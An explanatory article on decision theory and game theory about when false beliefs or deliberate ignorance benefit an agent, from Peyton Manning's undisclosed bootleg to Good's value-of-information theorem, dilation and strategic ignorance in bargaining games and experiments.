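# When inaccurate beliefs and chosen ignorance benefit an agent

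## How a false belief or a gap in knowledge can help

An agent is anything that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, an animal, a firm or some computer programs. Accurate beliefs usually help an agent get more of what it wants, because plans built on mistakes tend to fail. But game theorists, philosophers, psychologists and economists have described cases where an agent does better with a false belief, or with no settled belief on a question it could easily have answered. These cases work in different ways, and an argument that holds for one often fails for another.

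American football offers a small example of a useful false belief. In October 2013 the Denver Broncos were one yard from scoring against Dallas, and their quarterback, Peyton Manning, called a running play, in which the quarterback hands the ball to a teammate who runs behind the linemen as they push defenders out of the way. Manning instead kept the ball and ran round the side alone (a "naked bootleg") while the defenders crowded into the middle to stop a runner who didn't have it. In the club's own report, *Manning Shows His Wheels*, he explains that he had told nobody. He decided only as he reached the line, when he saw a defender follow a Denver player across the formation, so the linemen's belief about the play became false a few seconds after they formed it. Linemen who expect a handoff charge forward in earnest, and Manning thought that the harder they charged, the more convincing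 the fake would be. NESN's *Peyton Manning Didn't Tell Offense He Was Running Naked Boot Leg* (2013) adds that he had run the same play for his previous team in 2006 and had kept it from his teammates then too.

The linemen wanted the touchdown as much as Manning did, and a false belief helped them get it. It is hard to tell from one touchdown how much the belief helped, because the only evidence of how the linemen would have blocked if they had known the truth is Manning's opinion. He also said that the trick works about once every five years, since a defence that sees it every game will start to guard against it.

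### Credence, accuracy and reasons for belief

To believe something is to take it to be true, and a credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Some of Manning's teammates had seen him practise the bootleg, so a lineman might have had a credence of 0.98 in a handoff rather than 1. Accuracy is how close a credence is to the truth, and a scoring rule measures it as a number. A common scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Since there was no handoff, the lineman's score is 0.96, close to the worst possible score of 1, even though the play went as he would have wanted.

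How well an agent does by its own standards is a separate quantity, which decision theorists measure with utility, a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, a survey by Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues of models in which people decline free information, gives the standard formula for the expected utility of an act with two possible outcomes. The formula multiplies the utility of each outcome by the agent's credence that it will occur, then adds the two products. In the standard theory, the agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

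Because accuracy and utility differ, there are two kinds of reason to believe something. An epistemic reason is a fact that entails the belief or makes it likely to be true. A practical reason is a benefit of holding the belief. The philosopher Derek Parfit separates the two in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, while arguing against another philosopher, David Gauthier. Gauthier had imagined a demon who rewards people for holding certain beliefs about what is rational. Suppose, Parfit says, that the demon rewards the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. Everyone would then have an excellent practical reason to believe this, but it would still be false. More generally, the benefits of a belief don't support its truth, since one person might gain from a belief and another from its negation, and the two can't both be true.

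### Four routes from a belief to a result

A belief can affect how well an agent does by guiding the agent's choices, prompting a response from others who detect it, comforting or motivating the agent, or changing the fact it is about. A single belief can do several of these at once. For example, the linemen's belief guided their blocking, which the defenders read.

Beliefs ordinarily serve to guide choices, and this is the only role in which accuracy reliably benefits the agent. For example, a driver can cross a bridge or take a detour. The detour takes 35 minutes. The bridge takes 20 if it is open and 60 if it is closed, because she then has to turn back. Her evidence supports a credence of 0.6 that it is closed, so the bridge takes 44 minutes on average (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 60) and she should take the detour. If her credence were 0.2, she would expect the bridge to take 28 minutes, choose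 it, and lose 9 minutes on average. If her credence were 0.4, she would lose nothing, because she would still take the detour (the two routes break even at 0.375). Such an error can save time by luck, as when a driver who wrongly expects a closure avoids a pile-up on the bridge, but on average it either loses time or makes no difference.

"Reliably" applies only if the agent makes good use of what it knows. Trimmer and colleagues point out that some agents can't switch off automatic processing, so a piece of information leads them to a worse action than they would have chosen without it. This may happen to a dieter who learns where the biscuits are.

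When others can read an agent's beliefs, an accurate belief can help or harm the agent, depending partly on how they respond to it. Philosophers call an agent transparent if others can read its beliefs and dispositions, and translucent if they can read them imperfectly. Most people are translucent. A seller who sincerely believes his car is sound will probably persuade more buyers than one who knows the gearbox is faulty, and a tenant who visibly knows she has nowhere else to go will pay more rent.

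A false belief or a gap in knowledge can comfort someone even if nobody else knows about it. Trimmer and colleagues use the example of Huntington disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. A woman with one affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation, and a perfect test would move her credence from 0.5 to either 0 or 1. Suppose her credence affects how much dread she lives with, apart from any decisions she bases on it. If her dread were proportional to her credence, the test would leave her average dread unchanged, since it would be equally likely to remove the dread or double it. She has a reason to avoid the test if living with even odds is less than half as bad as living with the certainty that she has the mutation. She may also have a reason to take it, if she would plan her life differently once she knew.

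That person keeps an accurate credence and only declines to refine it. Trimmer and colleagues also describe models in which people choose whatever credence suits them. In such a model, a person who hasn't taken an HIV test has two serious options. He can believe he has no risk at all, which spares him anxiety but leaves a possible infection untreated, or he can believe in the smallest risk that would still get him to seek treatment. The belief's effect on his peace of mind conflicts with its effect on his choices, and whether a false belief helps him depends on which effect is larger. Similarly, a student who overestimates how much an extra hour of revision will raise his mark may be motivated to work longer, which helps him if his problem is laziness and harms him if it is lack of sleep.

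A belief can also affect whether it is true. Suppose that a nervous job applicant has a 0.2 chance of success if her credence in success is below one half, because she will mumble, and a 0.8 chance otherwise. Credences of 0.2 and 0.8 are then both fixed points, meaning that each is correct once its own influence on the outcome is counted. Both have the same expected Brier score, 0.16, so accuracy alone gives her no reason to prefer either, even though she is four times as likely to get the job with a credence of 0.8. If her record of past interviews supports 0.2, moving to 0.8 looks like wishful thinking, but the new credence would be correct.

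### Who installs the belief

An agent can acquire a useful false belief in several ways. The agent may choose it. Selection may spread it, as when animals with a certain bias leave more offspring. Training does something similar to a machine-learning system by adjusting it towards whatever earned reward. Or a designer may instill the belief, as Manning did with his linemen.

Parfit observes that it is not easy to acquire a belief when one's only reason for it is that holding it would be in one's interests. A person may need a burdensome indirect method, and Parfit's examples for acquiring an awkward disposition are drugs and hypnosis. The man in the HIV model in some sense knows his true risk when he decides whether to be tested, and he must then stop being aware of it to be comforted. Gaps in knowledge are much easier to choose than false beliefs, because a person only has to avoid looking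 at the information.

Natural selection can favour a false belief without anyone wanting the belief or knowing that it is false. *The evolution of strategic ignorance in strategic interaction* (Schmid and Hilbe, 2021) proposes two simple models in which ignorance can evolve among individuals who only maximise their own payoffs. This shows that such evolution is possible, but not that any particular human habit of avoiding information arose this way. Still less does it show that a person who thought the matter through would choose the habit, since she may not care about those payoffs, and the conditions that once rewarded the habit may no longer exist. Conversely, Trimmer and colleagues stress that a good model of how a brain comes to ignore information may not help explain why that kind of brain evolved. Likewise, a finding that many people refuse a genetic test is evidence about what people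 choose, but not about whether refusers' ancestors had more children.

Design differs again because the designer's aims are the ones that count. Those aims matched the linemen's on that play, but a designer's aims will often differ from the agents'. In *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, the economists Taneva and Wiseman (2025) study a designer who decides what private signal each agent will receive, when agents can publicly refuse to look at their signals. A designer who doesn't allow for refusal may get a result far from the one he intended, even when he is trying to maximise the agents' own payoffs. So even if some pattern of knowledge and ignorance would be best for a group, its members may not go along with it.

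### Neighbouring ideas

Several established terms describe parts of this topic, and people often confuse them. The least puzzling is rational ignorance, which means not learning something because the benefit of knowing it doesn't justify the effort. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, gives the example of a voter who could spend an hour studying politicians' records and so switch to a candidate whose policies would be worth $100 more to her. Her expected gain from that hour is $100 times the chance that her vote decides the election. If that chance is one in a million, she gains a hundredth of a cent. She is better off not spending the hour, though the knowledge itself would do her no harm.

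Strategic ignorance means refusing information, even when it is free, because having it would lead other people or one's later self to act in ways that leave one worse off. A forum post, *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, illustrates it with two parachutists who land far apart in mountains and have to meet. Each has a map and a radio and knows only his own position. One breaks his radio so that it can send but not receive, then announces where he is. Because he can't hear any proposal to meet halfway, the other spends two days climbing over to him. A dieter uses the same strategy against her later self when she asks her husband to hide the biscuits and not tell her where.

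Self-deception is forming or keeping a belief against one's evidence because of the benefits of holding it. For example, a man who gets chest pains whenever he climbs stairs may keep believing he has indigestion because the alternative frightens him. He already has the evidence that a strategically ignorant person would have avoided. Motivated belief is a broader term for any belief shaped at least partly by what the believer gains from it. It includes mild cases, such as a parent's slightly generous view of a child's drawing.

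"Rational irrationality" has two unrelated meanings. In the sense that comes from Parfit and the economist Thomas Schelling, it means rationally causing oneself to be irrational. A buyer might deliberately get so angry in front of the seller that he really would walk out on a deal that still suits him. Getting angry is then sensible, even though walking out would be foolish. Parfit's own example is a man who takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that an armed robber's threats can't move him. Caplan (2001), in *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, uses the phrase to mean that people indulge beliefs that feel good when the errors do them little harm. His surgeon might like to think that he operates just as well drunk, but doesn't let himself think so because patients would sue. The same surgeon freely votes on false economic beliefs. The irrational agent in Schelling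 and Parfit's sense usually gains because somebody else notices the irrationality, which Caplan's voter doesn't need.

The last idea, acting as if, means choosing as someone with a certain belief would, without holding that belief. For example, a hunter may handle a rifle as though it were loaded while knowing that it is empty. An observer may not be able to tell this from a false belief, since a hunter who wrongly thought the rifle was loaded would handle it the same way. In *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance*, the legal scholar Lewis Kornhauser identifies four things that "ignorance" may refer to. Two of them, disregarding a fact and relying on a claim known to be false, are closer to acting as if than to not knowing.

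If an agent can act as if something false were true, without any drawback, it gets whatever the false belief would have done for its choices and keeps its accuracy for other uses. The false belief adds a benefit only where pretence falls short. Manning could have told his linemen the plan and asked them to block as usual, but he judged that they wouldn't have blocked quite as hard. Parfit makes a similar point about trustworthiness. Someone who could appear trustworthy while remaining free to break his promises would do better than someone who really was trustworthy, so self-interest gives people a reason to be trustworthy only if they can't keep up the appearance. Pretence hardly works at all as a source of comfort. A woman who fears that she carries the Huntington mutation gets little relief from behaving as though she doesn't carry it.

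## Why free information normally cannot hurt

Free information never has a negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. The statistician L. J. Savage explained this informally by saying that "the person is free to ignore the observation", as Wheeler quotes him in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*. An agent that can act as if it had never made an observation should not expect to lose anything by making it, and may gain if the observation leads it to a better act.

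The British statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had tackled the same question in 1931. In her example, a card from a full pack lies face down, so the probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. But its back is marked, and only a fifth of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings. Both figures are correct relative to the evidence behind them, so it isn't obvious why a gambler should use 1/5. Hosiasson and Good both answered that a gambler who uses more evidence can expect to win at least as much as one who uses less. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had proved a similar result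 in a short note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, which stayed unpublished until 1990.

### The proof

Suppose an agent must pick one of several acts, and can first make a free observation with several possible outcomes. Write P(e) for its credence that the outcome will be e, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a given that outcome. Without the observation, the agent has to pick a single act to cover every outcome, so the most it can expect is

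max over a of [ Σ P(e) × EU(a | e) ], adding up over the outcomes e.

With the observation, it can pick a different act for each outcome, and expects

Σ P(e) × [ max over a of EU(a | e) ].

Let a* be the best act to choose without the information. Given any particular outcome e, the best act has at least as high an expected utility as a*, because a* is one of the candidates. Weighting both sides by P(e) and summing over the outcomes preserves the inequality, so the expected utility of choosing after learning the outcome is at least that of choosing beforehand. The difference is the value of the information, which is zero if a* would still be a best act whatever the outcome, and positive otherwise.

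I. J. Good thought his theorem also explains why people shouldn't ignore evidence they already have, since consulting one's own records is a nearly free observation. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) think he confused the maxim of basing beliefs on all of one's evidence with the maxim of seeking more evidence when it is free. In their view, the theorem supports only the second.

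### A worked example

Hosiasson also described a photographer who has to decide whether to travel on Sunday to a country town, where he can take his pictures only if the weather is fine. Suppose the trip is worth 10 to him if the weather is fine and −10 if it isn't, staying at home is worth 0, and his evidence supports a credence of 0.6 in fine weather.

| | Fine (0.6) | Not fine (0.4) | Average |
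| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better act in each case | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Without a forecast he should go, and his expected payoff is 2. With a perfect forecast he would go only in fine weather and his expected payoff would be 6, so the forecast is worth 4. The gain comes entirely from the bad days, when he avoids losing 10.

Imperfect forecasts can also be worth having. Suppose a forecaster issues two reports, each half the time. The first should move the photographer's credence to 0.9, and the second should move it to 0.3. He would go after the first, expecting 8, and stay at home after the second. His expected payoff averages 4 across the two reports, so the forecast is worth 2. If the reports should move him only to 0.65 and 0.55, he would go either way and the forecast would be worth nothing, even though it would make his credence slightly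 more accurate on average.

Ramsey's version of the proof shows why the forecast can't have negative value. A graph of the photographer's highest expected payoff against his credence in fine weather is flat at 0 up to a credence of 0.5, then rises steadily to 10 at a credence of 1. Ramsey proved that a curve of this kind is convex, meaning that it bends only upwards. A forecast may raise or lower the photographer's credence, but it doesn't change it on average (0.9 and 0.3 average 0.6). Because the curve is convex, the average of the expected payoffs at the possible new credences is at least the expected payoff at his current one.

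The theorem is about what the agent expects before it looks. A photographer who stays at home after the bad report will still miss a fine day three times in ten. His expectation also depends on his own credences, which may be wrong. If he trusts a forecaster who is in fact always wrong, he will travel only on bad days and average −4, when he could have averaged 2 by ignoring her. Trimmer and colleagues point out that the standard models assume the agent knows how the data relate to the world.

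According to Torsell, Hosiasson offered separate arguments for actual and expected gains. If a gambler's probabilities match the real frequencies, over many bets she will win at least as much with more evidence as without it. If they might not match, her own probabilities still give her an expected gain at least as large. The difference between actual and expected gains can matter in practice. In *When Ignorance Is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern (2004) found that, for certain prediction tasks with small samples, a statistician who starts from credences meant to favour no hypothesis and updates them correctly may predict worse than one who ignores the data.

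### What a false belief costs

The same figures can be used to calculate the loss from a false belief. If the photographer's credence in fine weather is 0.3 when his evidence supports 0.6, he expects −4 from going and stays at home, which loses him 2 on average. If his credence is 0.9, he rightly goes and loses nothing. The two credences are equally inaccurate: if the chance of fine weather really is 0.6, each has an expected Brier score of 0.33, compared with 0.24 for a credence of 0.6. A credence of 0.49 is much more accurate than 0.9, with an expected score of about 0.25, but it keeps him at home and loses him the full 2.

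As with the driver's belief about the bridge, the error does harm only where it changes a choice. A large error can therefore be harmless in one decision, but an agent usually relies on the same belief for several, including whether to gather more information. Suppose the photographer can buy the perfect forecast for 2. He ought to buy it, because it is worth 4. But with a credence of 0.9 he expects 8 without the forecast and 9 with it, so he won't pay more than 1. His overconfidence, which did no harm when he was deciding whether to travel, now loses him 2. If he were certain of fine weather, he would pay nothing for a forecast, and his mistake would be harder to correct.

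### What the proof assumes

The proof relies on five assumptions, and different exceptions arise when each one fails.

- The observation is free. Bradley and Steele take this to mean that the possible outcomes have the same utilities whether or not the agent learns. If learning takes money or effort, rational ignorance may be the better course. Wheeler quotes Savage's example of a bet on a remote digit of π, where working out the digit could cost more than the prize.
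- Learning doesn't change the facts that the decision depends on. This fails when an observation disturbs the thing observed. It also fails when other people respond to what the agent knows, which is how a player in a game can do worse by being better informed.
- The agent's preferences stay the same. Bradley and Steele use the story of Odysseus, who wants to stay on his ship but knows that the sirens' song will make him want to jump off it. People with weak wills face milder versions of his problem.
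- The agent expects to update by conditionalization and then to maximise expected utility. Conditionalization means that, on learning e, the agent's new credence in any claim equals its old credence in that claim given e. An agent that expects to reason or choose in some other way may prefer not to know.
- Beliefs have no value or effect of their own. This fails for the woman deciding whether to take the Huntington test and for the nervous job applicant.

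Several of these exceptions arise only when other people are involved, the agent's preferences change, or the agent cares about a belief for its own sake. But information can also have negative value for an agent that acts alone, has stable preferences and cares only about outcomes.

### When looking changes what is there

In Savage's theory, the agent has no control over the states of the world. Under act-state dependence, the probability of a state depends on what the agent does. Wheeler, citing *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) by Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, notes that many puzzling examples in decision theory turn out to involve act-state dependence.

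Suppose, for example, that the photographer wants pictures of birds that may be nesting on a cliff. The payoffs are the same as before, and his credence that the birds will be there on Sunday is 0.6. He could send an assistant up the cliff on Saturday to check, but the climb might scare the birds away. If it lowers the chance of finding birds on Sunday to 0.1, his expected payoff is only 1 (0.1 × 10) even with a perfectly accurate report, compared with 2 if he goes without checking. He should therefore not send the assistant. Ignoring the report wouldn't help him, because the climb would already have lowered the chance of finding birds.

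This happens only if the disturbance is severe. If the report is perfect, the photographer does better to send the assistant unless the climb would cut the chance from 0.6 to below 0.2.

### Agents who doubt their own updating

An agent may also doubt that she will update correctly on the information. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent who is uncertain whether she will conditionalize can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information, and that there are good reasons to be uncertain about this.

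The weak forecast shows how this could happen. Its reports should move the photographer's credence to 0.65 or 0.55, and he should travel either way. But he may suspect that he would overreact to the worse report and stay at home, giving up a trip worth 1 to him on average. Since the forecast can't improve his choice, any chance of overreacting is a reason not to look. With the stronger forecast, overreacting to the bad report would do no harm, because that report should keep him at home anyway. So an agent that doubts its own reasoning has most reason to avoid information that would seldom be useful even if it reasoned well.

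### Credences that widen on learning

The most surprising exception involves an agent who updates exactly as she planned. Some philosophers and statisticians think that when evidence is too thin to support a single probability, a rational agent may have an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities or a set of probability functions. Wheeler gives the example of a ticket that pays €100 if Germany wins the next football World Cup. He would pay up to €10 for the ticket and wouldn't sell it for less than €90, so his credence that Germany will win runs from 0.1 to 0.9.

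Now suppose someone will also toss a fair coin, which has nothing to do with football. Let F be the claim that the coin lands heads and Germany wins, or the coin lands tails and Germany doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent's credence in F is exactly 0.5, because for any probability p in her range for a German win, the probability of F is p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5. If she sees the coin land heads, F is true exactly when Germany wins, so her credence in F spreads to the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. If she sees tails, F is true exactly when Germany doesn't win, and the range is again 0.1 to 0.9. So she knows in advance that seeing the coin will make her credence in F much less precise, whichever way it lands, an effect statisticians call dilation.

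To show that dilation can make information harmful, Wheeler adds a choice. The agent must either take a bet that wins €1 if F is true and loses €1 if it is false, or pay €0.50 to avoid the bet. He assumes she follows a cautious rule called gamma-maximin, which picks the act whose lowest expected utility, across all the probabilities in her set, is highest. Before the toss, the bet has an expected value of 0, so she prefers it to losing €0.50. After she sees the coin, the bet's lowest expected value is −€0.80 (0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1), so she pays the €0.50. She can foresee that she will certainly lose €0.50 if she looks at the coin, and she expects to break even if she doesn't. She should therefore be willing to pay up to €0.50 not to see the coin.

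Savage's argument doesn't help her. She could still take the bet after seeing the coin, but she knows that her rule would then favour paying and that she will follow it. Bradley and Steele explain this kind of conflict by comparing the agent to a committee whose members each have a precise credence. Suppose that one member, the optimist, has a credence of 0.9 in a German win, and another, the pessimist, has a credence of 0.1. If the optimist could decide alone, she would take the bet after heads, expecting to gain €0.80, and pay the €0.50 after tails. That averages €0.15, which is better than the 0 she expects without looking, so she would want to see the coin. The pessimist would want to see it too, because she would do the reverse and also expect €0.15. But the committee follows gamma-maximin, so it pays the €0.50 either way, because the pessimist expects to lose the bet after heads and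 the optimist expects to lose it after tails. Each member therefore has reason to keep the result of the toss from the committee.

How much this counts against the theorem depends on how reasonable gamma-maximin is. Wheeler concludes that knowledge can be a disadvantage even for a lone agent, though he finds no mistake in the original proof. Bradley and Steele doubt that paying to avoid free evidence could be money well spent. They prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an act only if some other act has a higher expected utility on every probability in the set. After the toss, this rule would let the agent either bet or pay. They prove that an agent who follows it may pay to avoid free evidence but never has to. That seems the better conclusion, because we have reason to doubt a rule that obliges someone to pay not to see a coin toss, and an agent with precise credences never faces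 the problem.

### Whether every exception hides a cost

Defenders of the theorem often argue that in every apparent exception, the information isn't really free because learning it has a hidden downside. If so, the agent only has to weigh that downside against the benefit of a better choice, and the principle that free information can't hurt still holds.

This reply works well for some examples. Bradley and Steele mention a friend who offers to reveal the end of a novel or the details of one's surprise party. The knowledge would spoil the pleasure, so it isn't free. The reply also fits the birds on the cliff, although there the photographer loses some chance of success rather than paying a fee. The assistant's report would be worth 4 if it disturbed nothing, but the disturbance lowers his expected payoff with a perfect report from 6 to 1, which leaves him 1 worse off than with no report.

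It is less convincing for dilation. The agent can watch the coin for free, and every bet pays the same whether she watches or not, but if she watches, she can no longer rely on herself to take the bet. *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs* (Galanis 2021) shows that, for a single agent, information has positive value if and only if one direction of dynamic consistency holds. Dynamic consistency roughly means that the agent's later preferences agree with her earlier plans.

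If a cost is anything that leaves an agent worse off for having learned something, then free information can't hurt by definition, and the principle no longer helps anyone decide whether to look. A defender who counts the loss of a reliable plan as a cost risks making the principle empty in this way. Bradley and Steele's treatment of Odysseus is more useful. Odysseus treats his later self as another agent whom he doesn't fully control, predicts what that agent will do after hearing the Sirens' song, and has his crew tie him to the mast.

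## Choosing not to know when others can tell

Free information can't harm a lone agent who can act as if she had never received it. That ability may not protect her in a game, which economists define as any situation where each person's result depends partly on what others do. Others who can tell she has the information will expect her to use it, and may change their own behaviour in response. She can then end up worse off than if she had stayed ignorant, even if she makes the best possible use of the information.

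### A game where knowledge costs both players

Wheeler illustrates this with a game from the economist Martin Osborne. Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom and player 2 chooses Left, Middle or Right, without seeing each other's choices. The world is in one of two equally likely states. The table gives the payoffs in the first state, with player 1's listed first and the game's adjustable number, ε, set to 0.25. In the second state, the Middle and Right columns swap payoffs.

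| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.75 |
| Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

Suppose neither player knows the state. If player 1 chooses Bottom, player 2 gets 2 from Left and an average of 1.5 from either Middle or Right. If he chooses Top, she gets 0.5 from Left and an average of 0.375 from either Middle or Right. She should therefore play Left whatever he does. Player 1 can work this out, so he plays Bottom, and each gets 2.

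Now suppose player 2 learns the state, and player 1 knows this but doesn't know the state himself. Whatever player 1 does, Right is better for her than Left in the first state, and Middle is better for her than Left in the second. Player 1 therefore knows she won't play Left, so Bottom would give him 0. He plays Top and gets 1, and she gets 0.75. The information leaves her 1.25 worse off and him 1 worse off.

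She could promise to play Left anyway. But if he believed her and played Bottom, she would get 3 by breaking the promise and only 2 by keeping it, so he has no reason to believe her.

Being visibly unsure helps her in this game. A hint that moved her credence in the first state from 0.5 to 0.6 would do no harm, because Left remains her best choice as long as that credence is between one third and two thirds. But a confident false belief would be even worse for her than knowledge. If she were certain of the wrong state, and player 1 knew she was certain of one state or the other, he would still play Top, and she would choose the column that gives her a payoff of 0.

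Auster and Dana describe a card game for two players. A card lies face down. The first player says aloud whether it is red or black, and then the second player does the same. If only one of them names the right colour, that player wins 50, but if both do, they win 1 each. If nobody has looked at the card, the second player will name the opposite colour to the first, because copying him could win her at most 1. Each player then expects 25. If the first player looks at the card and the second knows he has looked, he will name the true colour and she will copy him, so they win 1 each.

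### When ignorance works

In both games, ignorance helps only because the other player can tell. If player 2 in Osborne's game learned the state while player 1 still thought she was ignorant, player 1 would play Bottom and she would get 3, which is 1 more than she gets by staying ignorant. If player 1 knew she had learned it, she would get 1.25 less than by staying ignorant.

However, she can't count on hiding that she looked if player 1 knows she had the chance. Looking would benefit her whichever row he chose, so he should assume that she looked and play Top. Taneva and Wiseman therefore assume in their model that everyone can see whether a player has refused information, and that a player who has refused it can't look later. Without those assumptions, looking would always be at least as good as not looking, and nobody would believe a player who claimed to be ignorant.

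Player 1 doesn't need to be certain that she hasn't looked. If he thinks she has looked with probability q, Bottom gives him 2 × (1 − q) on average and Top gives him 1, so he will play Bottom as long as q is below one half. A translucent player may therefore get the full benefit of ignorance if she is more likely than not to be ignorant.

The other player must also respond in a way that helps. If player 1 were a machine that always played Bottom, player 2 would lose 1 by not looking. Some people respond to ignorance by exploiting it. Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, cite a 1982 experiment by Roth and Murnighan in which negotiators made lower offers when they knew the other side did not know how much money there was to share.

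Ignorance that benefits the players may hurt someone else. Taneva and Wiseman imagine a government agency that wants to buy an internet connection from one of two companies. The agency needs one of two technical solutions, and a report on its operations would reveal which. If the small company reads the report, it will invest in the right solution and bid low, which forces the large company to bid low too, and each company gets a payoff of 1. If the small company visibly doesn't read the report, investing would be too risky, so it bids high. The large company can then safely bid high as well, and each gets 2. The agency wrote the report to get a cheap and suitable connection, but the connection it gets is neither cheap nor suitable.

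### Bargaining, investment and trust

Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that a bargainer can gain from ignorance if the opponent recognises it and takes it into account. Conrads and Irlenbusch explain the idea with two people about to collide on a crowded street. If only one of them has noticed, that person has to step aside. Someone who understands this might walk staring at the ground so that others make way.

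Staring at the ground may be a pretence, which works as well as real ignorance as long as others believe it. Real ignorance is more useful when others can test for knowledge. Schelling's parachutist might have done just as well by keeping his radio intact and only saying that it was broken, because the other man had no way to inspect it. But the parachutist would then have had to ignore every message he heard, including any that might trick him into replying.

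A seller's knowledge can drive buyers away. Wheeler discusses George Akerlof's analysis of used cars, where buyers fear that a dealer who knows which cars are bad will cheat them. Suppose half a dealer's cars are good, worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to the dealer, and the rest are bad, worth $2,000 to a buyer and $1,000 to the dealer. A buyer who can't tell them apart would pay up to $6,000 for a random car. But a dealer who can tell them apart won't sell a good one for $6,000, so the buyer should assume that any car offered at that price is bad, and only the bad cars sell. Dealers usually solve this by inspecting their cars and offering warranties, which gives buyers some of the dealer's knowledge. Wheeler points out that making the dealer as ignorant as the buyer would also work. A random car is worth $4,500 to a dealer who can't tell them apart, so he would sell any of them for $5,000,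 and both sides would expect to gain.

Ignorance can also encourage someone else to invest. In the hold-up problem, a person avoids a worthwhile investment because she expects a trading partner to take all the gains from it. Suppose a supplier can make a part for £100, and the part is worth £120 to the only buyer. For £8 she could install a machine that would cut her cost to either £40 or £60, with equal probability. If the buyer can see her costs and dictate the price, he will offer only what the part costs her to make. She would never recover the £8, so she doesn't install the machine, and he pays £100 and gains £20.

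If the buyer could see the machine but had publicly given up any way of finding out the supplier's costs, he would offer £60, because an offer of £40 would fail half the time. The supplier would make £20 when her cost was £40, which is £10 on average and enough to justify the £8. The buyer's gain would rise from £20 to £60. Taneva and Wiseman cite several economic models of this kind, in which the side with the bargaining power benefits from leaving the other side some private information.

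The economist Jacques Crémer made a related argument for keeping employees and suppliers at arm's length. An employer who knows that a worker is talented will want to keep him after a bad year, because a replacement would probably be less able. The worker can foresee this, so he has less reason to work hard. An employer who sees only results will replace him after a bad year, which makes the threat of dismissal believable. She will sometimes lose a talented worker who was unlucky, so keeping her distance benefits her only if the extra effort is worth more than the talent she loses.

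An agent can gain trust, as well as concessions, by choosing not to know something. A friend who agrees to help you move house without asking how many boxes there are seems more dependable than one who asks first. Game theorists model this with the envelope game. In each round, one player can help his partner or let her down. The amount he would gain by letting her down is written inside a sealed envelope. His partner sees whether he opens the envelope and what he then does, and decides whether to continue the relationship.

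Suppose that helping is worth 1 to each of them in every round. If he lets her down, she loses 20, and he gains 2 in nine rounds out of ten and 50 in the tenth. If she stays, there is a 90% chance of another round, so a lasting relationship is worth 10 to him. If he looks, he will resist the 2 but not the 50. That would give her an average of −1.1 a round (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20), so she should leave anyone who looks. He knows this, so he expects 10 from never looking and 6.8 from looking once, taking whatever the envelope offers and losing her. He does better not to look, even though he gives up every chance of gaining 50.

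The result depends on how much a betrayal would hurt her. If she lost only 5 rather than 20 from a betrayal, a partner who looked would still be worth 0.4 a round to her, and she would have no reason to leave him for looking. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) proposes a version without repeated rounds, in which people who don't look also show that large temptations won't sway them, which makes them more attractive partners.

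### Whether people choose ignorance strategically

People may decline information because they are lazy, squeamish or not curious. To test whether they also do it to influence others, an experimenter can compare how often they choose ignorance when others will know they chose it and when others won't. The other motives should be present either way, though a wish to look good may be stronger when people are watching.

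Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, made this comparison as part of an experiment with 254 people at the University of Copenhagen. Two players, A and B, each demanded a share of 100 points. If the demands added up to 100 or less, both got what they asked for; otherwise, both got nothing. A demanded first, but B had to decide beforehand whether to see A's demand. In theory, if A knows B will look, A can demand 99, because a self-interested B would rather have 1 point than none. If A knows B won't look, many splits are possible, but an even one is the obvious choice.

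Players kept the same role for 15 rounds and met a randomly chosen partner in each. On average, B chose ignorance 70.7% of the time when A could see whether B had chosen to look, and 18.2% of the time when A couldn't. The two versions differed only in whether A could see B's choice, so the gap is strong evidence that B chose ignorance strategically. B's average earnings, in points per round, show why the choice made sense.

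| | A could see B's choice | A couldn't see B's choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B didn't look | 46.3 | 21.4 |
| B looked | 31.2 | 33.7 |

Hidden ignorance did badly because A, expecting B to look, demanded about 60 points on average, while a B who hadn't looked usually demanded about half. Their demands often added up to more than 100, and then both players got nothing. This pattern is what the theory predicts, but the players chose for themselves whether to look, so some of the differences in earnings may reflect differences between the players who looked and those who didn't.

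Fewer than 40% of B players chose visible ignorance at the start, but more than 85% did towards the end. Those who had earned more from not looking in earlier rounds were more likely to do it again, which suggests that they learned partly by trial and error. By contrast, most B players who couldn't show their ignorance looked from the start.

The advantage was also smaller than the theory predicts. When A knew that B would look, A demanded 63 points on average rather than the predicted 99, probably because B players often punished greed. In a version where B always saw the demand, 70% of B players who faced a demand of 80 asked for more than the remaining 20, which left both players with nothing. A player who is willing to lose money to punish an unfair demand gains less from ignorance.

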